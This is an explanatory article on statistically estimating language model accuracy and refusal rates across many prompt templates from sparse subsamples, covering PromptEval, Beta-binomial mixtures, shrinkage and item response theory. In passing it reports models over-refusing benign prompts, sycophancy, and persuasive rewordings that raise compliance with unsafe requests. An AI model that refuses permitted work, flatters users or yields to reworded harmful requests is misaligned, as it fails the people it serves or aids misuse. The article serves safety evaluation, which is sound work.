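# Estimating language model behavior across many prompt templates from sparse subsamples

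## What is being estimated, and why not run every template?

Researchers measure what a language model can do, or will do, by sending it a fixed set of questions and scoring the replies. They put each question in a prompt template, which is the surrounding text that can give instructions, lay out the answer options, and show where the answer goes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) prints several templates for the same kind of multiple-choice question. One opens with "Answer the following multiple-choice question" and requests only the letter. Another tells the model to think step by step and put the letter on the last line. A third gives no instruction and follows the question with "The answer is:". These differences would not change the exam for a human test-taker, but they often do for a language model, so its score under one template can be a poor guide to its score under the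 others.

Running many templates would show how a model's behavior varies across them, but it takes many times as much compute. Since 2024 researchers have proposed running a small fraction of the template-question pairs and statistically estimating the results for the rest. They developed this approach mostly on accuracy benchmarks. Running many templates also multiplies the compute needed for safety tests, which record whether a model refuses a request or misbehaves rather than whether it answers correctly.

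### The grid

Take $I$ templates and $J$ items, where an item is one question, task or request that fits into any of the templates. Lay them out as a grid with templates as rows and items as columns. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds an outcome $Y_{ij}$, either 1 or 0; on an accuracy benchmark, 1 means a correct answer. A template's score is the share of 1s in its row:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}.$$

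This notation comes from *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating all the $S_i$ from few cells. The paper summarizes the scores with two functions: $F(x)$ is the share of templates whose score is at most $x$, and $Q(p)$ is the smallest $x$ for which $F(x) \ge p$. So $Q(0.5)$ is the median template score, and with 100 templates $Q(0.05)$ is the fifth-lowest.

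Filling the grid takes $I \cdot J$ calls to the model. With 100 templates and 100 requests, that is 10,000 calls for one model, plus another 10,000 if a second model has to judge each free-text reply. The budget is the number of cells an evaluator runs. Maia Polo and colleagues assume a budget below about 5% of the grid, which here means fewer than about 500 cells.

### How far the template moves the score

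The best-known early measurement is by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the instructions fixed and varied only the formatting, meaning separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. On 53 classification tasks, they drew ten formats per task and recorded the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst's. The widely quoted spread of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, is an extreme. The median was 7.5 points, which is a better guide to what an evaluator should expect, though ten formats can only understate the true range. Format also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, the lead reversed by at least 2 points under another format with probability 0.14.

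In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase task instructions and checked the results by hand. They ran the usable paraphrases, more than 175 for the average task, across 20 models and 39 tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%, which suggests that how well a template works depends on the model. Even with only 100 items per template, the study required about 6.5 million model outputs, and the team left OpenAI's models out of the main evaluation partly because GPT-4 alone would have cost thousands of dollars.

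Those models are old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of perturbation, it reports the drop in score from the clean prompt to the worst variant. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's, with reasoning set to minimal, by 5.7. Typos and similar damage to words lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, but typos alter the item as well as the template, so these figures overstate the effect of changing the template. Padding the prompt with stray quotation marks, spaces or newlines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and each commercial model's by less than 2. Among the six open-weight models, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

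More useful for estimation is the way the Brittlebench team split the variance of the outcomes:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much items differ in difficulty regardless of wording, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much correctness on the same item changes with the wording. The prompt share was roughly half for most open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. It is an upper bound, because each item was run only once with each template and some answers would have flipped on a re-run with the same wording.

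A model's accuracy can change without a change in its ability. In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 generations from four models, much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether the scoring script could parse the answer.

Refusal rates also vary with phrasing, and can vary more. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, rewrote 440 unsafe requests in 20 styles. A style is looser than a fixed template, since every request gets its own rewrite, but it corresponds to a row of the grid. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests, 32% when they were phrased as questions, and 90% when they were supported by a logical argument. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (November 2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested 20 such styles on 17 model configurations. The small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1%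 of the original requests and 91.5% under its most effective style. These high rates are maxima over styles that include deliberate persuasion, so they don't predict compliance in everyday use.

Milder changes have more mixed effects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 36 biology research prompts under several system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 86.7%, but the whole increase came from one system prompt that told the model to refuse when in doubt. Without that prompt, Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 never refused more than 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 still ranged from 0% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of the time under every system prompt, which Weidener and colleagues attribute to a filter in front of the model.

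Even an innocent change of context can change how often a model refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. On the French prompts about sexual content, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% with no prefix and 56% after a prefix that invoked a supreme court. Qwen 3 stayed near zero either way. Layout matters as well. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), models correctly answered many multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge but refused the same questions when the options were removed.

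Other misbehavior, such as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user asserts, has been studied less. Across the seven models in *AfriSyCo* (2026), the effect of assertive wording ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 percentage points. An instruction to verify independently lowered the overall rate of sycophancy but nearly doubled the extra effect of assertion, from 20.5 to 40.2 points.

### Five different targets

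The question "How does the model behave across templates?" can mean at least five things, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

The mean over all cells, $\bar S = \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i,j} Y_{ij}$, is suited to comparing models in general. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend such averages to model developers who care about robustness. This mean is also the easiest quantity to estimate, since a random sample of cells is enough, without any model of the grid.

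The distribution of performance across templates, $F$ or equivalently $Q$, matters when users will write prompts of varying quality. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could get, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get.

Another quantity to estimate is the score $S_i$ of a specific template. Companies shipping a product with a particular system prompt need this score, as do people choosing the best template from a list. Knowing the distribution of scores isn't enough, because an estimate can get the sorted list of scores exactly right while assigning them to the wrong templates.

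The worst template is the one with the lowest $S_i$ when 1 means a correct answer, and the highest when 1 means misbehavior. It matters to safety auditors and anyone else who has to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Cao and colleagues, in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), found that the worst prompts mostly differ from model to model, so an auditor cannot assume that the worst template for one model is also the worst for another.

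Last comes the union rate, the share of items on which at least one template produces the behavior:

$$U = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_i Y_{ij}.$$

Someone trying to extract harmful help can reword the same request again and again and needs only one success, so for misuse this is often the relevant figure. When 1 means misbehavior, $\bar S \le \max_i S_i \le U$ always holds, and the gaps can be enormous. Here are three invented grids of 100 templates by 100 requests, each with exactly 200 misbehaving cells:

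| Where the 200 cells fall | Mean | Median template | Worst template | Union rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every template fails on the same 2 requests | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Every template fails on 2 requests, spread evenly over all 100 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 95 templates fail on one request; 5 templates fail on the same 21, that one included | 2% | 1% | 21% | 21% |

The first two grids have identical template distributions. No method that reports only template scores can tell them apart.

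### What counts as a 1

Safety researchers code outcomes in two opposite ways. Xie and colleagues and Latif and colleagues write 1 for harmful assistance, so a high rate is bad. Weidener and colleagues write 1 for refusal, which is good or bad depending on whether the request deserved one. If every reply were plainly one or the other, switching codings would change each $S_i$ to $1 - S_i$ and the 95th percentile of compliance to the 5th percentile of refusal. The union rate does not convert this way, because one minus the union rate of compliance is the share of requests that the model refuses under *every* template, whereas the union rate of refusal is the share that it refuses under at least one.

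Some replies are neither refusals nor usable answers, and the estimated rate depends on how they are counted. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the prompts in one of the benchmarks that Latif and colleagues used, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe lowers the rate to 11.7%, although the model refused no more requests. Requests in cipher have a similar effect in SORRY-Bench, because most models reply with nonsense and the judge scores it as refusal. The difference is largest in RefusalBench, where DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no system prompt was 93.3% if "non-responsive" replies counted as refusals and 15.0% if they did not, because one of the judges had given that label to long, substantive answers.

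$Y_{ij}$ is a judge's label, and it is more reliable for refusal than for unsafe compliance. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two automated judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply was a refusal, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.955 on Gemini's replies and 0.951 on DeepSeek's. On whether a reply was unsafe compliance, kappa was 0.471 and 0.213, and switching judges moved Gemini's unsafe-compliance rate from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same replies. Rewording the judge's instructions can also shift a harmful rate by more than 20 points, according to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026). Refusal is not the same as harm, however, and a template that seems to raise the harmful rate by a few points may only have changed how the judge labels the replies.

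### When a cell has no fixed value

Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At any temperature above zero, the same template and item can give 1 on one run and 0 on the next. Each cell therefore has a probability $p_{ij}$ of giving 1 on a single run, and the template score to estimate is the average of the $p_{ij}$ across the row.

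*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often refusals change between runs by running 876 harmful requests 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests changed label at least once among refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, partly because of rounding differences on the hardware and partly because the judge labeled inconsistently. One run is therefore enough for most requests. The unstable requests were mostly those with unclear harm, especially requests for copyrighted text.

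Randomness barely changes the mean, because the flips average out, but it can greatly inflate the union rate. Suppose the template makes no difference and each request has a 1% chance of eliciting the behavior on any run. Over 100 templates, the chance of at least one hit is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, so an evaluator would record a union rate of about 63% even though wording had no effect. Distinguishing this from a real effect of wording requires running the same template-request pair repeatedly. Weidener and colleagues ran each of theirs five times, which on a grid of 100 templates and 100 requests would take 50,000 calls instead of 10,000.

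## Why is averaging each template's few answers misleading?

A random sample is enough to estimate $\bar S$, the mean over all cells. If every cell is equally likely to be picked, the average outcome over $B$ sampled cells is an unbiased estimate of $\bar S$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{\bar S(1-\bar S)/B}$. For a mean refusal rate of 0.90 and 800 sampled cells, that is about one percentage point.

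The draw can also be balanced so that every template has nearly the same number of cells, as does every item. Maia Polo and colleagues repeatedly pick a template at random from those with the fewest cells so far, then match it with one of the least-used items it has not yet been paired with. The procedure treats all templates alike and all items alike, so each cell still has the same chance of selection and the average stays unbiased.

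Elaborate methods rarely improve much on random sampling. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compares ways of choosing a subset of a benchmark's items to predict a model's overall score. On one benchmark for AI agents, with subsets of 2% to 50% of the items, random choice was off by 1.36 points on average, the paper's own method by 1.20, and TinyBenchmarks, a more complex method than random choice, by 4.19.

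Random choice does matter, though, because if a run stops partway through a list sorted by difficulty, the missing cells differ systematically from the rest and bias the average. In simulations of this kind of missing data, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that the rank correlation between simple averages and the true ranking fell from 1.000 to 0.242 as more cells went missing and the differences in difficulty grew.

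### Noise makes the templates look too different

To get the template distribution, an evaluator might do the same thing row by row: average each template's own cells, then sort the averages. Let $n$ be the number of cells per template and $\hat S_i$ the average outcome over template $i$'s cells. With randomly drawn items, each $\hat S_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $S_i$. The set of estimates is still too spread out, because each one carries its own sampling error:

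$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S_i) = \mathrm{Var}(S_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[S_i(1-S_i)]}{n}.$$

$\mathrm{Var}(S_i)$ is the real difference between templates, and the fraction is noise. (The formula treats $n$ as small next to the number of items; a draw that covers much of the row has slightly less noise.)

If an evaluator has 100 templates and 1,000 harmful requests but runs only 800 of the 100,000 template-request pairs, each template gets 8 answers. If the templates' true refusal rates have mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03, real differences contribute 0.0009 to the variance of the templates' average refusal rates, and sampling noise contributes 0.0111, about twelve times as much. The noise alone has a standard deviation of about 0.106, and the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.110.

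Averaging distorts the tails most. The true 5th percentile is about 0.85. With eight cells, a template can only score 8/8, 7/8, 6/8 and so on, and the estimated 5th percentile, the fifth-lowest of the 100 averages, is 0.75 in slightly more than half of random draws and 0.625 in nearly all the others. There is also an even chance that at least one template scores 0.5 or less, although the worst true rate is probably around 0.8. To reduce the noise to the size of the real differences, the evaluator would need 100 cells per template, or 10,000 in total.

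A common measure of the error is the W1 error (Wasserstein-1 distance), the average gap between the sorted true scores and the sorted estimates. In the example, the plain averages have a W1 error of about 6.5 points. Reporting 0.90 for every template would give a W1 error of only 2.4 points.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking a single output per prompt can inflate the apparent effect of wording in the same way.

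Adding templates doesn't remove the error that comes from having few answers per template. The psychologist F. M. Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s while trying to estimate the distribution of ability among many people who had each answered only a few test questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong et al., 2019) analyzes it as a collection of coins with unknown biases. With $n$ tosses per coin (answers per template), the W1 error of the sorted averages stays of order $1/\sqrt n$ no matter how many coins there are.

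The same tosses contain more information than the averages show. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an example in which someone tosses each of many coins twice. About a quarter of the coins land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land once each way. Averaging each coin's two tosses gives estimated biases of 0, ½ and 1. But if the true biases varied much around ½, more coins would have landed the same way twice, so almost all of them must be close to fair.

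With $n$ tosses per coin, the probabilities of the counts depend only on the first $n$ moments of the distribution of biases (its mean, its mean square and so on), which limits how accurately any method can estimate that distribution. Tian and colleagues proved that, for any method, some distribution exists on which its expected W1 error exceeds $1/(4n)$, or about 3 points for $n = 8$. Vinayak and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable, reaches an error of order $1/n$ when there are enough coins.

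The simplest fix is to estimate the noise variance and subtract it from the observed variance, a classical method that *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) applies to experiments run at many sites. In the refusal example this gives 0.0120 − 0.0111 = 0.0009. The method is correct on average, but with only 100 templates the result has a standard error of about 0.0018, twice the estimate, and often comes out negative.

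### Shrinkage makes them look too similar

An evaluator who cares about individual templates can improve the estimates by pulling each one toward the common mean. This is called shrinkage, and it is a way of borrowing strength, that is, using the outcomes of other rows to estimate this one. If the amount of pull is itself estimated from the data, the method is a form of empirical Bayes. In the simplest version, with $\mu$ the mean of the true scores, $\tau^2$ their variance and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, the shrunken estimate is

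$$\tilde S_i = \mu + \gamma\,(\hat S_i - \mu), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is about 0.075, so the estimate for a template that refused five of its eight requests moves from 0.625 to 0.88, and the estimate for one that refused all eight moves from 1 to 0.91. The typical (root-mean-square) error for a single template falls from 0.106 to 0.029. Reporting 0.90 for every template would do almost as well, with an error of 0.030, because eight cells give very little information about any one template.

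As a set, the shrunken estimates are now too close together. Their standard deviation is 0.008 instead of 0.03, and their 5th percentile is 0.89 instead of 0.85. This follows from a general theorem of Louis and Ghosh, which *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (Ginestet, 2011) presents for problems such as mapping disease rates by area. The best guess for each unit under squared error is its posterior mean, which is its expected value given the data. The variance of these means is always smaller than the expected variance of the true values, unless the data leave no uncertainty about how the units differ.

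Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, distinguished three aims: good individual estimates, good ranks and a good histogram. No single set of estimates is optimal for all three. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, measured how often these aims conflict in simulated education trials spread over many sites. Posterior means had the lowest error for individual sites in all 702 settings. For estimating the distribution of effects, constrained Bayes beat posterior means in 694 settings, and Shen and Louis's triple-goal method beat them in 688.

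Constrained Bayes finds the best individual estimates whose mean and variance match those of the true values. In the simple model above, this means replacing $\gamma$ with $\sqrt\gamma$, so the estimates move less far toward the mean. Because only the mean and variance have to match, the result can be poor when the true distribution is lopsided, as it can be when refusal rates crowd just below 1. The triple-goal method estimates the whole distribution by averaging the units' posterior distributions, orders the units by expected rank, and assigns them evenly spaced quantiles of the distribution in that order. Ginestet notes that this method relies heavily on the assumed prior distribution.

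For the example, and assuming that the evaluator already knows the mean of 0.90 and the spread of 0.03, the options compare as follows:

| Estimate for each template | Standard deviation of the set | 5th percentile | Typical error for one template | W1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 8 cells | 0.110 | 0.75 | 0.106 | 6.5 points |
| 0.90 for every template | 0 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 2.4 points |
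| Shrunk by $\gamma$ | 0.008 | 0.89 | 0.029 | 1.8 points |
| Shrunk by $\sqrt\gamma$ (constrained Bayes) | 0.030 | 0.86 | 0.036 | 1.1 points |
| True scores | 0.030 | 0.85 | | |

Constrained Bayes gives the best distribution of the four, but for any one template it does worse than reporting 0.90. This matters for PromptEval, which computes an expected score for each template and estimates $F$ and $Q$ from the sorted scores. Those scores can have the wrong spread even if each one is the best available guess for its template.

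### Fitting the distribution directly

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates the distribution of success probabilities across templates directly, without first estimating each template's probability. Its statistical model was built for repeated attempts at the same task, where each task has its own success probability and the evaluator wants to know, for example, how often a language model would succeed at least once in 60 tries. The paper then applies this model to templates instead of tasks.

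Each template $i$ has an unknown probability $\theta_i$ of producing outcome 1 on a random item. If the evaluator runs $n_i$ cells for that template, the number of 1s, $y_i$, follows a binomial distribution with parameters $n_i$ and $\theta_i$. The $\theta_i$ are draws from a distribution shared by all templates, which the evaluator wants to estimate.

The simplest choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it narrows as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. The refusal example, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03, corresponds to $\alpha = 89.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$. Under this distribution, the posterior mean for a template with $y_i$ refusals in 8 cells is $(89.1 + y_i)/(99 + 8)$. This is as if the evaluator had already seen 99 answers from that template, so eight more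 barely change the estimate.

One Beta distribution cannot describe a pool in which most templates behave alike and a few behave very differently, as happened when a single system prompt accounted for the whole rise in Nova Pro's refusals. Tironi and colleagues therefore use a mixture of $H$ Beta distributions with weights $w_h$ that sum to 1. Averaging over the unknown $\theta_i$ gives the probability of the count $y_i$ in closed form:

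$$P(y_i \mid n_i) = \binom{n_i}{y_i} \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h \, \frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha_h + y_i,\; \beta_h + n_i - y_i)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha_h, \beta_h)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function. With $H = 1$ this is the Beta-binomial model.

The fit maximizes the sum of $\log P(y_i \mid n_i)$ over the templates that have at least one observed cell. A numerical optimizer starts from ten points for each $H$ from 1 to 4. A larger $H$ always fits at least as well, so Tironi and colleagues choose the $H$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which charges for extra parameters:

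$$\mathrm{BIC}(H) = -2\,\ell_H + (3H-1)\log I_{\text{obs}}.$$

Here $\ell_H$ is the maximized log-likelihood and $I_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of templates with data. A mixture has $3H-1$ free parameters, consisting of two shapes per component and $H-1$ weights. With $n$ cells per template, the data determine only $n$ moments, so they can identify at most $n$ parameters. Eight cells therefore allow at most three components. In the experiments with repeated tasks, the criterion selected a single component in 95% of fits and never selected four. The procedure takes at most 1.4 seconds on one processor core.

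Once the fit is done, the share of templates with a score of at most $x$ is

$$\hat G(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{\hat H} \hat w_h \, I_x(\hat\alpha_h, \hat\beta_h),$$

where $I_x$ is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution. To find the 5th percentile, the program searches for the $x$ at which $\hat G(x) = 0.05$, halving the interval 60 times. For a list of $I$ estimated scores, it does the same at the levels $(i - \tfrac12)/I$. Tironi and colleagues compared such lists with the true sorted scores on three accuracy benchmarks and found a lower W1 error than that of an item response model, a kind borrowed from educational testing, that used the same outcomes and nothing else.

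The fit avoids both earlier errors. Its binomial part accounts for sampling noise, so only variation beyond that noise widens the Beta distribution, and the quantiles come from the whole distribution rather than from a list of cautious per-template estimates. However, the fit cannot make up for missing data. In the refusal example, the model predicts that about 44 of the 100 templates will refuse all eight requests, 37 will refuse seven, 15 six and 4 five. If every template had a true rate of exactly 0.90, the expected counts would be 43, 38, 15 and 3. Chance variation in these counts is far larger than the differences between the two sets, so a single fit at this budget could easily estimate no spread at all, or twice the true spread.

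### What the counts leave out

The model uses only the pair $(y_i, n_i)$ for each template, so it cannot use information about which items produced which outcomes. It therefore gives no estimate of the union rate, and it does not identify the worst template. When the behavior is rare, most templates return eight 0s, so the fit has almost no information.

There is also a gap between $\theta_i$ and the score $S_i$ on a finite set of items. Under the model's assumptions the scores vary more than the probabilities:

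$$\mathrm{Var}(S_i) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}{J}.$$

With a mean of 0.90, the extra term is negligible for 1,000 requests, but for 100 requests it has a standard deviation of 0.03, as large as the real spread in the example. It is usually smaller in an actual grid, because the formula assumes that each answer is an independent toss with probability $\theta_i$, while many items give the same result almost every time.

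The model leaves out this shared difficulty, as Tironi and colleagues acknowledge, but the difficulty is large on real benchmarks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and fitted a Beta distribution to each model's success rates across problems. Both shape parameters were far below 1, which means that a model solves most problems either nearly always or nearly never.

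Differences in item difficulty do not bias the Beta fit as long as each template gets its own random draw of items. Each draw gives the template's correct proportion on average, with nearly binomial noise, regardless of why individual answers are 0 or 1. But if an evaluator runs every template on the same eight requests, an unusually easy set shifts the scores of all 100 templates together, and the shift can't be detected from the counts.

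When requests are drawn at random for each template, ignoring differences in their difficulty makes the estimates less precise. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests under every template and complies with the other 10 under every template. Every template then has a true refusal rate of exactly 0.90, but averages of eight cells would still have a standard deviation of about 0.10 because some templates would draw more of those 10 requests than others. If the evaluator runs 800 cells in a balanced way, each request appears under eight different templates and gets the same outcome all eight times, which is strong evidence that the template makes no difference. The Beta model can't use this evidence because it is fit only to each template's total.

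## How does item response theory fill in the cells that were not run?

An evaluator who looks only at totals cannot tell a weak template from one that happened to be run on hard items. Educational testers have the same problem when students take different versions of an exam. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares examinees who took two forms of a college admission test that shared only some questions. It uses item response theory (IRT), which gives each respondent and each item a parameter and computes the probability of a correct answer from the two. The shared questions show how the two forms differ in difficulty, and the model then gives a probability for each question that an examinee never saw.

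### Templates as test-takers

Researchers had already applied IRT to language models by treating each model as an examinee. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 395 models on a leaderboard of about 29,000 questions and used three quarters of the models to estimate the item parameters. To score a new model, they ran it on as few as 100 questions per dataset, estimated its ability from those answers, and predicted its results on the rest.

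In PromptEval, Maia Polo and colleagues hold the language model fixed and put the templates in the examinees' place. The most basic version uses the Rasch model, the simplest model in IRT:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

In their conference slides, Maia Polo and colleagues describe $\theta_i$ as how good the template is and $\beta_j$ as how hard the question is. The difference $\theta_i - \beta_j$ is the log-odds of a 1. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Raising $\theta_i$ by one unit adds 23 percentage points on an item at 50% but only 7 on an item at 88%. If 1 means refusal, a blatantly harmful request has a very low $\beta_j$, because the language model refuses it under almost any template.

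The Rasch model gives a template with a higher $\theta_i$ a better chance on every item, so it can't represent a template that helps on some items and hurts on others. The IRT model in *tinyBenchmarks* is more flexible because it gives each respondent between 2 and 15 abilities and lets items differ in how much they depend on each one. Hundreds of complete rows are enough to fit that many parameters, but a single grid with 95% of its cells empty has too little data.

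At the maximum-likelihood solution, the predicted probabilities over a template's run cells add up to the number of 1s it scored, and the same holds for each item. Suppose two templates each got three successes in four tries, one on easy items with $\beta = -1$ and the other on hard items with $\beta = 1$. Matching the 75% success rate requires $\theta = 0.1$ for the template with easy items and $\theta = 2.1$ for the one with hard items. The predicted success rates on an item of difficulty 0 are then 52% and 89%. The difficulties are estimated from how other templates did on the same items, so each template's predictions also depend on the other templates' results.

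### Replacing template parameters with features

The Rasch model has many parameters for the amount of data available. With 100 templates and 1,000 requests, it has 1,099 free parameters, while the refusal example had a budget of 800 cells. The count is one fewer than the number of rows plus columns because only differences between $\theta$ and $\beta$ matter. Maia Polo and colleagues call the large number of parameters a major limitation of the basic version.

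Their remedy is to describe each template by a short list of numbers $x_i$ and to compute its parameter from them, $\theta_i = \psi^\top x_i$, with the same weights $\psi$ for all templates. Psychometricians have used this form since the 1970s under the name of linear logistic test model. PromptEval gets the features in one of three ways:

- A pretrained sentence encoder turns the text of the template into a vector, and principal component analysis reduces it to 25 dimensions.
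- A script counts visible properties of the template, such as line breaks, colons, dashes, question marks, capitalized words and spaces.
- A BERT encoder learns the features from complete grids of other language models. For the benchmark MMLU this meant about 1.1 million template-item pairs, with 70 hours of GPU training and roughly 350 more to choose the settings, so it only pays off for someone who expects to test many more models.

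Features help because templates share them. If 40 of the 100 templates contain a colon and each template has eight observed cells, 320 cells help estimate the effect of a colon, but only eight help estimate a free $\theta_i$. The evaluator can also predict the score of a template that was never run, as long as its features lie within the range covered by the templates that were run.

The drawback is that two templates with the same features must get the same $\theta_i$. This could be a problem for the one-word swap that hurt one model and helped another in Mizrahi and colleagues' tests, because counting colons does not distinguish the two templates and an encoder may give them similar embeddings. Maia Polo and colleagues report a related result for three language models on MMLU, using templates generated by changing one formatting feature at a time. The number of features by which templates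 differed had no significant correlation with the spread in their accuracy, though for two of the three models the closest templates did seem to differ less in accuracy.

A fuller model would let each template differ from what its features predict. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* describes such a model, which has features for respondents and items plus a normally distributed random term for each respondent and each item. PromptEval has no such term, so it leaves out any variation between templates that the features miss. This omission narrows the estimated distribution, while errors in the 25 weights tend to widen it.

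Maia Polo and colleagues kept a separate $\beta_j$ for each item in every version they tested, because item features brought no improvement in preliminary tests. So only the number of template parameters falls. With 100 templates and 100 items, the total number of parameters drops from 199 to about 125. With 1,000 items, it drops only from 1,099 to about 1,025, which is still more than the 800 cells that were run.

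### Choosing the cells and fitting the model

Drawing cells at random from the whole grid leaves some rows and columns nearly empty. With 800 cells and 100 templates, a template gets eight cells on average, but about four templates would get three or fewer. On a grid with 1,000 requests, about 450 requests would get no cell at all. PromptEval avoids most of this with two-way balanced sampling, which always picks the next cell from the least-used templates and requests. Every template then gets exactly eight cells. Of the 1,000 requests, 800 get one cell and 200 get none; with only 100 requests, each gets eight. The choice of cells doesn't depend on any outcomes, which satisfies the model's assumption, stated by Chen and colleagues, that whether a cell is missing is unrelated to its value.

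The evaluator then fits the parameters to the set $\mathcal{E}$ of run cells by maximizing the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{E}} Y_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1-Y_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij}), \qquad p_{ij} = \sigma(\psi^\top x_i - \beta_j).$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression with one row of data per run cell. For example, if a template with two line breaks and one colon is run on item 7 and the outcome is 1, the row contains the outcome 1, the feature values 2 and 1, and a marker in the column for item 7. To get the Rasch model instead, the evaluator replaces the features with a marker for the template. The fit takes seconds on a laptop. Outcomes have to be 0 or 1, so if a judge gives graded scores between them, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest converting the scores with a cutoff that makes the number of 1s match the sum of the original scores.

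The formula fails when a row or column contains only one kind of outcome. Chen and colleagues point out that the maximum-likelihood estimate then does not exist, because the parameter goes to plus or minus infinity. This is common at small budgets. In the refusal example, the model would refuse all eight requests for about 44 of the 100 templates, and the Rasch fit would predict a 100% refusal rate for each, the same as the plain average. A template described by features avoids this problem because its parameter also depends on other templates.

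Items with a single cell are a worse problem, and template features do not solve it. When an item has only one outcome, its parameter can fit that outcome perfectly by going to infinity, so the outcome gives no information about the template. On the grid with 1,000 requests, no request has more than one cell, so the likelihood gives no information about which templates refuse more. The same problem affects the smallest MMLU experiment in the PromptEval paper for a subject of average size, where 200 cells are spread over a grid of about 23,000.

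A working implementation therefore has to keep the parameters from growing without limit, which the formula alone does not do. Chen and colleagues suggest capping them at a large constant. Many logistic regression packages instead add a quadratic penalty on large coefficients, which acts like a normal prior and shrinks the estimates. With a penalty, an item with no observed cells gets $\beta_j = 0$. If the model has a constant term, this treats the item as typical. Without a constant term, the fit gives the item a 50% chance of refusal under a template with $\theta_i = 0$, which is a poor default when the language model refuses 90% of the requests. At small budgets, the result therefore depends on the penalty as well as the data.

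### From predictions to template scores

The fitted model gives a probability for every cell, but PromptEval keeps the real outcome wherever there is one. Let $\mathcal{J}_i$ be the items run with template $i$, and let $\lambda_i$ be their share of all $J$ items. The estimated score is

$$\hat S_i = \lambda_i \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}_i} Y_{ij} \;+\; (1-\lambda_i)\cdot\frac{1}{J-|\mathcal{J}_i|}\sum_{j\notin\mathcal{J}_i}\hat p_{ij}.$$

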